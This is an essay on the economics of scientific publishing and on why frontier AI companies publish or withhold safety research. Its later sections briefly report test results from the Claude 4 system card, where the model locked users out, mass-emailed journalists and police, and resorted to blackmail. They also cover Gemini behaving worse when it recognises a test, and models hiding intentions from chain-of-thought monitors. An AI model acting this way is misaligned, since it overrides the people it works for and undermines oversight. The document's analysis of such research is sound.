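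Part of that gap arose because the public project had sequenced medically important genes first. Williams therefore also compared each gene before and after it became free, and compared Celera genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003. Scientists had shown about equal interest in the two groups beforehand. They published more about genes once the restrictions ended, but several years later they still knew less about those freed in 2003. Celera's terms seem to have reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

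Celera's data was open to view, so disclosure alone was not enough to get people to build on it. The world may still have been better off with Celera. The public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 after the company was founded, and Celera might never have tried to sequence the genome without the prospect of charging for its data.

Patents seem to have a similar but smaller effect on academic work. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, studied 340 papers from *Nature Biotechnology*. The authors or their employers later received patents on the findings in 169 of them, on average about three years after publication. Each of these findings was therefore unprotected for a time and then patented, while the information in the paper stayed the same.

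After the patent was granted, citations to the paper fell by 9 to 17 per cent relative to similar papers without patents, or by 10 to 20 per cent in the published version of the study (2007). Murray and Stern suggest that between one in eleven and one in six of the researchers who would have built on the paper chose another project. The decline grew over time and was concentrated among papers with no company authors, perhaps because readers already expected companies to patent their findings.

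A drop in citations does not always mean that researchers abandoned projects, and the patented papers were still cited about as often as the others four or five years after publication. But companies that controlled patents sometimes gave researchers good reason to avoid the patented work. In 1984, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard published their work on a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and the patent followed in 1988. DuPont, which held the licence, demanded rights over later discoveries made with the mouse and wanted to review papers by scientists who used it.

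### The two rewards compared

A firm can both publish and patent the same finding, so it doesn't always have to choose between these rewards, although they have different requirements.

| | Patent | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| What the discoverer discloses | Enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, at least in principle | Enough to convince other researchers, though often not the data or materials |
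| When | Usually 18 months after applying | As soon as the paper comes out |
| Who may use it | The owner and anyone with a licence, until the patent expires | Everyone, immediately |
| Who pays | Customers and licensees | Whoever funds the research, usually taxpayers, universities or foundations |

The last row gives the best argument for patents. A patent lets a firm recover the cost of its research from the people who benefit, without a funder having to predict which projects are worth paying for. A patent may well be the better arrangement for an invention that no public body wants to fund and that selling the product would reveal anyway.

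Priority works better than a patent for knowledge that is mainly useful in further research, because the discoverer gives up the right to refuse to let others use it. Priority also covers discoveries that nobody can patent, such as the flaw Hermann found in von Neumann's proof.

Neither patents nor priority does much to encourage openness before a discovery is complete. David notes that firms racing for a patent hide every step, even when they intend to publish the result. Scientists do the same when the final step earns most of the credit. He cites simulations suggesting that the duplication and delay caused by this secrecy can waste far more than having too many firms in the race.

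### Patents on safety methods

A safety finding is any result, method, test or failure report that bears on whether an AI system is safe. A patent could plausibly cover some of the methods, such as a procedure for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a program that checks an AI agent's commands before a computer runs them, or a chip that records how people are using it. Software has long fit awkwardly into the law, which developed separately for machines and for texts. David quotes a description of programs as "machines which are implemented in the form of text". Copyright would protect the code of a safety program, but not the idea behind it.

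A patent could not cover the discovery that a model behaves better when it detects signs that it is being tested, or a report that a promising training method failed, because these are facts. Other companies may need such facts as much as they need any method.

Most of the methods that might qualify for a patent are like the furnace temperatures used to make an alloy, which are hard to work out from the finished product. A company trains its models on its own computers, and a competitor who uses a finished model usually can't tell exactly how it was trained. The owner of a patented training method would have trouble catching anyone who copied it, so a company that wants to keep its advantage has good reason to choose secrecy. Chip designs are harder to keep secret because a rival can buy a chip and take it apart.

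If a company did patent a safety method and enforce the patent, it would slow the spread of something that does the most good when every developer uses it. Suppose that a method would save a rival company £1 million in product failures and spare the public £20 million in harm. If the licence costs £2 million, the rival will refuse it, because the licence costs more than the rival would save and the public isn't a party to the negotiation. Yet using the method would produce £21 million in benefits at almost no extra cost. The rival could try to invent a method that avoids the patent, but its safety researchers would be working on a problem that somebody had already solved.

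The owner could instead let everyone use the method for free. Nobody would then be harmed by exclusion, but the owner would earn no licence income, and reputation would be the main reward. A paper would earn that reputation sooner and for less money, and it would generally stop anyone else from patenting the method later.

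## Why do profit-seeking firms let their scientists publish?

A firm can charge for what it discloses in a patent but not for what it publishes in a paper. Yet company scientists wrote about 8 per cent of American science and engineering papers in 2010, according to figures in Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*. Some firms publish far more than others. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, report that scientists at the drug company Merck produced over 10,000 papers between 1985 and 1997, while those at the chip maker Intel produced 665.

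Firms might let their scientists publish because it helps them hire good scientists, keep up with research done elsewhere, impress outsiders or stop rivals from patenting the same thing.

### A cheaper way to hire

A scientist who wants credit for her work may accept lower pay from a firm that lets her publish. Ordinary salary data can hide this trade-off, because the best scientists can demand both more money and more freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists in 1998 and 1999, most of them looking for their first long-term job. Sixty-six had more than one research offer, for a total of 166 offers with an average salary of about $62,000.

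Across the whole sample, job offers that allowed publishing paid about the same as those that did not. But when Stern compared offers made to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25 per cent less, or roughly $15,000 a year at the average salary.

The size of this discount is uncertain. Ninety-one per cent of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on about ten that didn't. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out university jobs. But he found a similar pattern using a different measure. Firms that gave scientists stronger incentives to publish also offered lower salaries.

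Not every scientist would accept lower pay in order to publish. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates about this trade-off. Some would be very reluctant to give up publishing whatever the pay, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. *The Price of Silence*, their study of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that some see publishing as a burden.

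A secretive firm could therefore hire people who don't care about publishing without paying them extra. But more able scientists tend to care about it more. Those who thought highly of their own ability, or had trained at leading universities, wanted more money to give up publishing. This may explain why Stern found such a large discount, since biologists with several job offers were probably more able than average. More able candidates also expected higher pay at firms that let them publish, so such a firm can hire them for less than a secretive firm could, but still has to pay them more than other scientists.

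The saving on salaries may not last, either. A scientist who publishes because she enjoys contributing to her field may stay on a lower salary for years, but one who publishes to attract other employers will eventually ask for a rise or leave.

### Keeping up with other people's research

Even a firm whose scientists had no interest in credit might want them to publish. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that a firm needs research experience of its own to understand and use research done elsewhere, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A company without protein chemists can buy the same journals as everyone else but may not notice which paper matters to it.

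This is a better explanation of why a firm would do research than of why it would publish. Nathan Rosenberg supplied the link to publishing in 1990, when he described basic research as a "ticket of admission" to the network in which scientists exchange information. Scientists learn a good deal from conversations and unpublished work, and those who contribute information are more likely to receive it.

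The best evidence comes from drug companies. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found in 1998 that firms whose scientists wrote more papers with publicly funded researchers did better at discovering drugs. In earlier work, they had estimated that encouraging publication raised research productivity by about 40 per cent.

Stern doubts that all of this gain came from access to outside science. If open firms pay scientists 20 per cent less, and salaries make up two-thirds of research spending, they can employ nearly 15 per cent more scientists for the same money. That alone would explain more than a third of the measured gain. Open firms may also attract better scientists, which would explain some of the rest.

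Other studies complicate the theory further. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that university knowledge affects the research of established American firms only when it reaches them through inventions or newly trained PhDs. If so, a firm could get much of what it needs by hiring PhDs and buying inventions. Their history of the 1920s and 1930s, *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, concludes that firms began doing basic research to make up for American universities, which were behind the scientific frontier. The firms may also have wanted to understand what Europeans were doing.

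### Impressing outsiders and blocking patents

Diana Hicks argued in 1995 that a company's papers advertise the knowledge it hasn't published. Readers of a good paper on a new material can infer that the firm has skilled people, equipment and unpublished know-how. That may persuade an investor to invest in the firm or another laboratory to trade information with it. Published trials can also help sell a drug, because doctors and regulators have reason to distrust a company's advertising.

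Arora, Belenzon and Sheer offer a partial test of whether firms publish mainly to build a reputation. They found that citations to a firm's papers in close competitors' patents were associated with a lower stock-market value for the firm. This counts against reputation as the main reason for publishing, because firms should then gain from such citations, which confirm that their work is good. It does not rule out all signalling, since a paper can reassure a regulator even if no competitor cites it.

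A firm can also publish to keep a finding out of a rival's patent, because an invention already in print no longer counts as new. This suits a firm that expects to earn little from patenting a method but would lose a lot if someone else's patent stopped it from using the method. In a patent race, a firm that is behind may publish part of its work to make the next step look obvious. If this works, the leader has to achieve more before it can get a patent, which gives the other firm time to catch up.

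Most of the work on publishing to block patents is theoretical, and this motive explains only some kinds of publication. For decades IBM printed short descriptions of inventions in its own *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which was enough to block patents on them. A firm with no other motive would have little reason to let its scientists spend months getting a paper into *Nature*.

### Bargaining over a paper

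Gans and colleagues model how a scientist's wish for credit can change what a firm discloses. The scientist and the firm bargain over her wage, whether to patent and how much to publish. She cares about money and credit, while the firm cares only about profit. Publishing makes it more likely that a rival will imitate the product. A patent may block imitators, but it also gives them some information.

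If the two have equal bargaining power, her wage is

w = ½[Π − k − F(Π − π) − bd + u].

Here Π is the firm's profit if nobody imitates the product, π is its profit if somebody does, F is the chance of imitation and k is the cost of the research. The scientist values publishing at bd and could get u elsewhere. The minus sign before bd means that the more she values publishing, the less the firm has to pay her.

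Suppose, with invented figures, that the product earns £300,000 without an imitator and £100,000 with one. The research costs £140,000, the scientist has another offer worth £60,000, and she values publication at £20,000. If they keep the finding secret, there is a 20 per cent chance of imitation, which costs the firm £40,000 on average. Subtracting this and the research cost leaves £120,000 before her wage. Without an agreement, she would get £60,000 elsewhere and the firm would get nothing, so together they gain £60,000 by agreeing. They split that gain equally, so she earns £90,000 and the firm keeps £30,000.

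| | Chance of imitation | Profit before her wage | Her wage | Wage plus value of publishing | Firm's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20% | £120,000 | £90,000 | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| Paper only | 35% | £90,000 | £65,000 | £85,000 | £25,000 |
| Patent only | 20% | £120,000 | £90,000 | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| Patent and paper | 25% | £110,000 | £75,000 | £95,000 | £35,000 |

Without a patent, publishing would cost the firm £30,000 in expected profit, and the scientist values it at only £20,000, so they would not agree to it. With a patent, publishing costs the firm only £10,000. The scientist takes a £15,000 wage cut in exchange for a paper she values at £20,000, so she and the firm each gain £5,000. If she valued publishing at less than £10,000, they would not agree to publish even with a patent.

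In this example, the patent is worth having only because it makes publishing the paper worthwhile for the firm. Gans and colleagues find more generally that patents and papers tend to go together, because a patent may stop rivals from using what they read and may already have disclosed much of the paper's content. Stronger patents can therefore lead to more publishing, and scientists who care more about publishing can give firms more reason to patent.

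This fits the contrast between Merck and Intel, since patents protect drugs unusually well. Many company papers also have a matching patent. The share was 54 per cent in a sample from biotechnology journals and 30 per cent in nanotechnology.

Gans and colleagues also cite the company Human Genome Sciences, which published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004, after gene patents became harder to get. This evidence is weaker because the company applied for more patents over the same period, and its shift from finding genes to developing drugs could also have reduced its publishing.

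The model assumes that firms would always rather disclose less, so it leaves out the benefits of publishing for absorptive capacity and reputation. A firm that gains these benefits might allow publication without a patent or a lower wage.

### Why firms publish less than they used to

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) found that publication by company scientists declined from 1980 to 2006 in a range of industries. The value attributable to firms' scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. *Killing the Golden Goose?*, the 2015 version of the study, links these changes to globalisation and to firms narrowing their range of businesses. A company with fewer products would plausibly have fewer uses for an unexpected discovery.

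Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied 3,807 American manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015. Relative to sales, the firms' publications fell by about 60 per cent, while their patents showed no clear trend. The firms could have been doing less research or hiding more of it. But research's share of corporate research and development also fell, from over 31 per cent in 1985 to about 20 per cent in 2008, so much of the decline in publishing probably reflects a decline in research.

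One study of who used each firm's papers found that firms went on to publish more when their own patents cited their research, and less when the patents of close competitors cited it. At the sample average, one more citation from the firm's own patents was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, and one more from a competitor's patents with about 0.2 fewer.

A fashionable subject could lead both a firm and its rivals to do more research, which would hide some of the harm from rivals using the firm's research. They therefore also looked at changes in rivals' patenting caused by research tax credits, and estimated a larger harm. They still don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

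Over the period, competitors' use of corporate science rose by about 350 per cent and firms' use of their own rose by about 150 per cent. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer calculate that these increases could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in publications. That looks too high, because they multiply their estimates by these percentages, which is unreliable for such large changes. Compounding the same estimates gives a fall in publications of about 13 per cent, or roughly a fifth of the 60 per cent decline. On this calculation, competitors' use of published research still matters, but most of the decline must have other causes.

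Findings may also spread faster than they once did. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, points out that Xerox had photocopying technology almost to itself around 1950 and could patent a range of related techniques. When IBM scientists in Zurich announced a new kind of superconductor in the 1980s, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks.

The decline was smallest in the life sciences, where patents are strongest, as the model by Gans and colleagues would predict.

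### Bell Labs

Bell Labs is the most famous example of a company lab that published. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, set it up in 1925. The lab's scientists built the first transistor in December 1947 and kept it secret for about six months while the company prepared its patent applications. They then announced it and published the physics behind it. AT&T protected the invention before its scientists claimed the credit, much as the firm does in the last row of the table.

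AT&T lost little by this openness because it had a telephone monopoly. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return, and its local telephone companies contributed part of their revenue to research. A published discovery could improve equipment across the network, but no rival telephone company could use it to take many of AT&T's customers. AT&T also had good reason to show regulators that its monopoly benefited the public.

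Antitrust law added to the pressure to share. In 1949 the US Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. In 1952, with the case still pending, Bell Labs taught engineers from about forty companies how to make transistors. Each company had paid $25,000 in advance for a licence. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but was largely confined to regulated communications and had to license its existing patents, mostly for free. It now had less to lose if others used its discoveries in computers or radios, because it could not enter those markets itself.

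The antitrust case explains the generous licensing better than it explains the papers. Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer published their Bell Labs experiments on electrons in 1927, and Davisson shared a Nobel prize for this work in 1937, twelve years before the lawsuit. The monopoly probably mattered more, since it paid for the research and limited the harm from disclosing it. But the monopoly can't be the whole explanation, because Peter Shor published his algorithm for quantum computers from Bell Labs in 1994, ten years after AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. By then the laboratory had a reputation to keep up and employed many scientists who expected to publish. AT&T transferred most of Bell Labs to a new company, Lucent, in 1996, and the laboratory's basic research later shrank.

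### Where corporate publication has lasted

Bell Labs and the drug companies suggest that a firm is most likely to go on publishing when:

- **Rivals can do little damage with its findings.** AT&T had a monopoly, and drug companies have strong patents. The American firms that took up basic research between the wars also tended to be large and to face few competitors.
- **It can use the research itself.** Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto produced ideas that helped Apple and Microsoft more than Xerox, but the laser printer repaid its cost.
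- **The scientists it most wants care about publishing and could work elsewhere.** Otherwise it can hire people who will keep quiet for no extra pay.
- **It needs to convince people who trust published evidence,** such as doctors and regulators.
- **It can pay for research that may take years to be useful.** AT&T could do so from telephone charges.

No study has tested all five together. The first two have the best statistical support, and a firm that loses them may cut its research even if its scientists would accept lower pay to continue. Frontier AI companies compete hard for researchers who could easily leave, but they also sell similar products to the same customers.

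## What do alignment researchers at AI companies gain and lose by publishing?

Alignment researchers at frontier AI companies publish, although rivals can read and use their papers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the newest count. It includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, whether from a model pursuing the wrong aims or from misuse. It excludes research on making models more capable, and the model cards in which companies describe how they built and tested a model.

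| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Google DeepMind published seven papers in five months, a pace of about 17 a year, which is faster than in any of the previous three years.

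These numbers depend heavily on which papers are counted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that includes reliability and found 1,178 papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing, work that developers mostly do before releasing a model.

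Paper counts also miss a good deal of safety work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, which is more than the index counts for the whole company since 2023. Some research appears only on blogs. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched.

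OpenAI opened its own alignment blog in December 2025. The first post, *Hello World*, promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including unfinished ideas. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the alignment team gives a personal explanation for the blog. The researcher found more safety research inside the company than they had expected when they joined, but much of it was too short or informal for the main blog and had nowhere else to go.

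Researchers at rival companies sometimes publish together. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a statement about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They argued that people can catch some bad behaviour by reading this reasoning, and that developers should try to preserve the opportunity. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models in a pilot exercise and published the findings. Companies can share warnings and test results like these more easily than the methods they use to build their products.

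### Who decides what comes out

Most public information about the companies' publication rules comes from staff, who often speak anonymously. The most specific report is an April 2025 *Financial Times* story about Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the company had tightened its vetting to protect its lead in AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers.

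The fullest source on OpenAI and Anthropic is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post that combines answers from current and former employees with earlier writing by others.

| Company | Date | Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI; several people must approve a paper | Reported, from current and former staff |
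| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Recent experiments on AI debate not yet published; nor is most work on safeguards | Official, from the safety team |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Most safety work unpublished | Anecdotal, from a former employee, Calvin French-Owen |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Approval takes more steps than it did a few years ago | Anecdotal, from an unnamed former policy researcher |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | New blog for alignment work that would otherwise stay inside | Official |
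| Anthropic | Late 2023 | Publishes safety research even when this hurts it commercially, though not all of it | Anecdotal, from an unnamed employee |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Researchers "generally very free to publish", but teams weigh the effort | Anecdotal, from an unnamed senior researcher |

The embargo may not affect alignment research much. The *Financial Times* described it as covering strategic papers, and Shah and Farquhar list many publications from their team. Because an embargo delays papers without cancelling them, yearly counts are a poor way to detect one. More worryingly, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

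OpenAI staff disagree about how much of the company's safety research is published, though perhaps less than it seems. Leo Gao, a researcher there, says that most of its research on existential risk is published. French-Owen was describing safety work in general, most of which he thought dealt with practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, so both could be right. But Steven Adler, who has left OpenAI, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao concedes that he may be unusually willing to ignore such pressure.

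The former policy researcher also said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* relays a similar claim from anonymous sources, who told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research about AI's harm to the economy. Those findings aren't alignment research, but a press office would have much the same reason to dislike them.

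### What a paper is worth to its author

A researcher who improves a model's safety without publishing builds a reputation mainly among her colleagues. A paper lets other employers and funders judge her work, so it can still help her if she leaves or the company closes her team. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, its members could take their publication record with them. A former employee recalled that the team had mostly been free to publish.

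Papers can also change what other people work on. Shah and Farquhar believe their team helped persuade the field that a model's written reasoning is worth preserving. Researchers had often dismissed it as an unreliable account of what the model was doing. The team argued that on hard tasks a model needs to write out its reasoning to get the right answer, so the reasoning should be informative in the cases that matter most. For someone who took the job to make AI safer, this influence may matter more than citations.

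The main thing researchers lose by publishing is time. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Shah said that his team increasingly needed people who want "to do the obvious thing and land it", meaning get it into the product, more than people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. He thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest technical influence on whether AI systems are safe. If so, a researcher could do more good by spending three months getting a safeguard into Gemini than by spending them writing a paper. The safeguard could also do more for her standing with her managers.

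Delays during review are probably a smaller cost. The university researcher with the heat-resistant metal had a discovery worth £40,000 in credit and a 30 per cent chance of losing the race within a year, or about 16 per cent within six months. If second place earns 21 per cent less, as Hill and Stein found for protein structures, a six-month embargo costs her about £1,400. AI research moves faster, but even a 60 per cent chance of losing would raise the cost only to about £5,000. An alignment researcher would lose more if the company had replaced the model she studied by the time her paper appeared, because fewer people would care about the result.

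Shares in the company tie a researcher's interests to its profits, but only loosely. Suppose, with invented figures, that she holds £2 million of shares in a company worth £200 billion. If her paper helps rivals and costs the company £50 million, her shares lose £500, far less than £40,000 of credit. If the paper reveals a flaw that frightens investors and takes 1 per cent off the company's value, she loses £20,000. Her shares therefore give her almost no reason to keep a useful method from competitors, but a much better reason to worry about an alarming result. An executive who owns 2 per cent of the company would lose £1 million in the first case and £40 million in the second, and would get little of the credit in either. This may be why companies rely on managers' approval, rather than share ownership, to keep researchers discreet.

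### Which findings get out

An AI company has broadly the same reasons to publish as a drug company or Bell Labs. Publishing can attract researchers and persuade outsiders that the company's work is sound. But a safety paper may help a competitor, produce bad headlines or give legislators an argument for stricter rules. Whether the company gains overall depends on what the paper reports.

| Finding | Who gains from publication | Who would probably object |
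|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the company's own model | Users, and developers whose models may share the flaw | Press officers and lawyers |
| A method that also improves products | Rivals and their customers; the researcher, who can show it to other employers | Product managers and executives |
| A failed approach | Teams that would otherwise try it | Few people, but nobody may have time to write it up |
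| A test that others can use | Outside researchers and regulators; the company, if its test becomes the standard | Anyone who expects the company's models to do badly on it |

Companies sometimes publish flaws in their own models. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises a test, apparently because it took the test to be about strategic ability. OpenAI believes developers should be careful about rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide its intentions. It later found, and disclosed, that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning to a limited extent when training some models it had already released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Having a fix and some reassurance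 to report must have made the disclosure easier to approve.

The second row of the table contains dual-use findings, which are safety findings that also help people build more capable products or cause harm. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and it then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. Similarly, a technique that stops a model from getting good scores without doing the task makes the model safer and more useful to programmers.

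A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* suspects that companies are reluctant to publish work on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, because so much of it is useful for products. This could explain why Google DeepMind hasn't yet published its experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. But Shah and Farquhar give no reason, and the team has discussed its approach in a public talk. Commercial value doesn't stop every paper, since the same team has published lessons from building probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

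Sharing failed approaches takes little work and helps other researchers. For some time Google DeepMind's interpretability team concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing, so the team moved most of its effort elsewhere and publicly explained why. Shah and Farquhar think this influenced researchers outside the company. Less prominent teams have less reason to publish their failures. If writing up a failure takes two months and saves five other teams six months each, the field gains thirty months of research, but the author loses two months and probably gets little credit. A manager may also notice that staying silent leaves competitors to waste time on the same approach.

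Tests are the easiest of the four to publish. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automatically testing AI models for bad behaviour, is public, and Google DeepMind built its own test, Gram, on top of it. Gram focuses on sabotage and uses more realistic situations. Anthropic gained influence over how a competitor tests its models without explaining how to train Claude. The main risk is that a published test can end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen the test before.

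### The reaction to the Claude 4 system card

Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and its behaviour in tests. In some tests, a user was doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". According to the card, the model would frequently take "very bold action", including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic also reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail.

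Readers of *On closed-door AI safety research* argued about press coverage of Claude. One had seen many articles vilifying Claude and thought Anthropic was being punished for publishing research that other companies kept to themselves. Another thought the criticism was reasonable, believing that Anthropic wanted Claude to report its users. This reader wrote that all cars sometimes fail to start, but that people may fairly blame a manufacturer that advertises the fault as a way to enforce parking rules. A third replied that Claude's system card describes the behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes", so Anthropic had plainly not meant to advertise it.

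These few readers' impressions don't show that Anthropic lost customers or staff, but the readers' disagreement illustrates a drawback of publishing. A company that reports strange behaviour in a test can't control whether people take the report as a warning or a boast, and it may look worse than a rival that never ran the test. One commenter suggested testing several companies' models together, so that the headlines would be about AI models in general.

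Anthropic kept publishing. The index lists 20 safety papers from the company in 2025, more than from any other, and the institute's expert panel gave it a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade among the nine companies. Praise from experts probably helps with hiring, but it may not matter much to a business choosing a chatbot.

Companies can also be criticized for not publishing. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes the complaint that followed. The lawmakers could complain because Google had promised a specific kind of document and anyone could see it was missing. Nobody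 is waiting for a particular alignment paper, so a company that withholds one is much less likely to be publicly reprimanded.

### The safety-hoarding hypothesis

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a company's decision to withhold or delay important safety research for commercial gain. A company might want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It might keep a method in reserve until the law becomes stricter, then win customers from rivals that struggle to comply. It might even hide a method that works but is too expensive for it to run, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's own models lack it.

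"Why Scientists Publish" is confident that AI companies keep some safety research to themselves, but much less confident about the reasons, which it offers as speculation. It suggests that innocent explanations probably account for most of the unpublished work. Teams under pressure to improve the next model may never find time to write a paper. A lot of safety engineering makes a known technique work slightly better, which is useful but hard to present as a discovery. Some results, such as a reliable way around a released model's safeguards, would help criminals, and early results can cause a false alarm.

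Researchers might also withhold work because models learn from published text. Shah told Wiblin that a few years ago some researchers wanted to add more alignment research to the training data to make models better at helping with it. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering it out, partly because descriptions of malicious AI might teach a model to behave maliciously, and partly because a misaligned model could use details of the safeguards to evade them. These are better reasons to filter the research out of training data than to keep it secret. Alex Turner, who has written about the first danger, does not think pessimists should keep quiet, because their writing is a tiny part of the trillions of words and word fragments in the training data.

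The best evidence of hoarding comes from another industry. In a 2025 study that the post describes, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work on self-driving cars about why their companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one remarked on how many cars were collecting the same data around the Bay Area. But a self-driving car company has to show that its vehicles are safe before it can put them on the road, so knowing more about safety can get it to market sooner. AI companies have mostly been able to release chatbots without showing that they are safe, so safety knowledge should be less valuable to them commercially, unless regulation changes this.

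One reader raised the stronger objection that a business will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Being the only company with a method for preventing catastrophe would therefore attract few customers. The author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate, since a model that takes computing power without permission is both a nuisance to the customer and a sign of something more dangerous.

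If the reader and the author are both right, companies should mostly withhold methods that prevent ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones. Research that bears only on catastrophe would have little commercial value, though a company's press office might still object to publishing it. Lack of time should mainly keep small improvements from being published, whatever kind of risk they address. OpenAI's blog offers a partial test, because it makes publishing easier without reducing the commercial risk. If the blog publishes many minor results while useful training methods remain unpublished, lack of time and commercial caution are probably both limiting what researchers publish.

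### What outsiders cannot see

Testing the hypothesis properly would require knowing what the companies have not published. Suppose one company has 25 important safety findings, another has 100, and each publishes 20. Both would have the same total in the institute's table, although the first is sharing 80 per cent of its findings and the second 20 per cent. Commenters on Finke's analysis similarly doubted that public data could show how much of a company's research on its leading models concerns safety, since companies publish so little of the rest.

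A list of papers that companies refused to release would help, but it would be incomplete, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper. It is also hard to tell whether a company will publish a finding later or never. Unpublished findings don't always stay within one company, either. A former OpenAI employee said breakthroughs tend to spread informally, so competitors in the same city may hear about a method long before a university or a company in China does.

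Outside evaluators could learn more by working inside AI companies, but they may not be free to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear revealing trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that those secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

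## Would rival AI companies gain by sharing safety findings?

Strevens and Heesen modelled scientists who want credit, but much the same arithmetic applies to companies that want profit. It suggests that AI companies have little reason to publish their steps towards a more capable model. They might still gain from an agreement to share safety findings, if those findings don't help any company build that model first.

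### Most of the profit comes last

In Heesen's model, scientists publish each stage of a project because they earn enough credit along the way. An AI company earns most of its money at the end, when it has a product to sell. Suppose the first stage is worth 1 to whoever publishes it and the second is worth 4. A company that finishes the first stage before an equally fast rival can expect 1 + 4/2 = 3 if it publishes and 1/2 + 3 = 3.5 if it doesn't, so it holds back. For publishing to be as good a choice, the first stage would have to be worth at least 2, or at least 3 if the company works three times as fast as its rival.

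This applies only to results that are steps towards the product. If a finding doesn't help a rival reach the next stage, the company keeps its lead after publishing it, so it gains even if it receives only a little credit.

### An agreement limited to safety

In the earlier example of Strevens's model, pooling knowledge raised each team's chance of winning from 0.375 to 0.42. But when pooling cut a team's race-clinching probability from 0.5 to 0.3, its chance of winning fell to 0.348, so it refused to share. With these figures, a team should refuse any exchange that leaves its race-clinching probability below 0.375.

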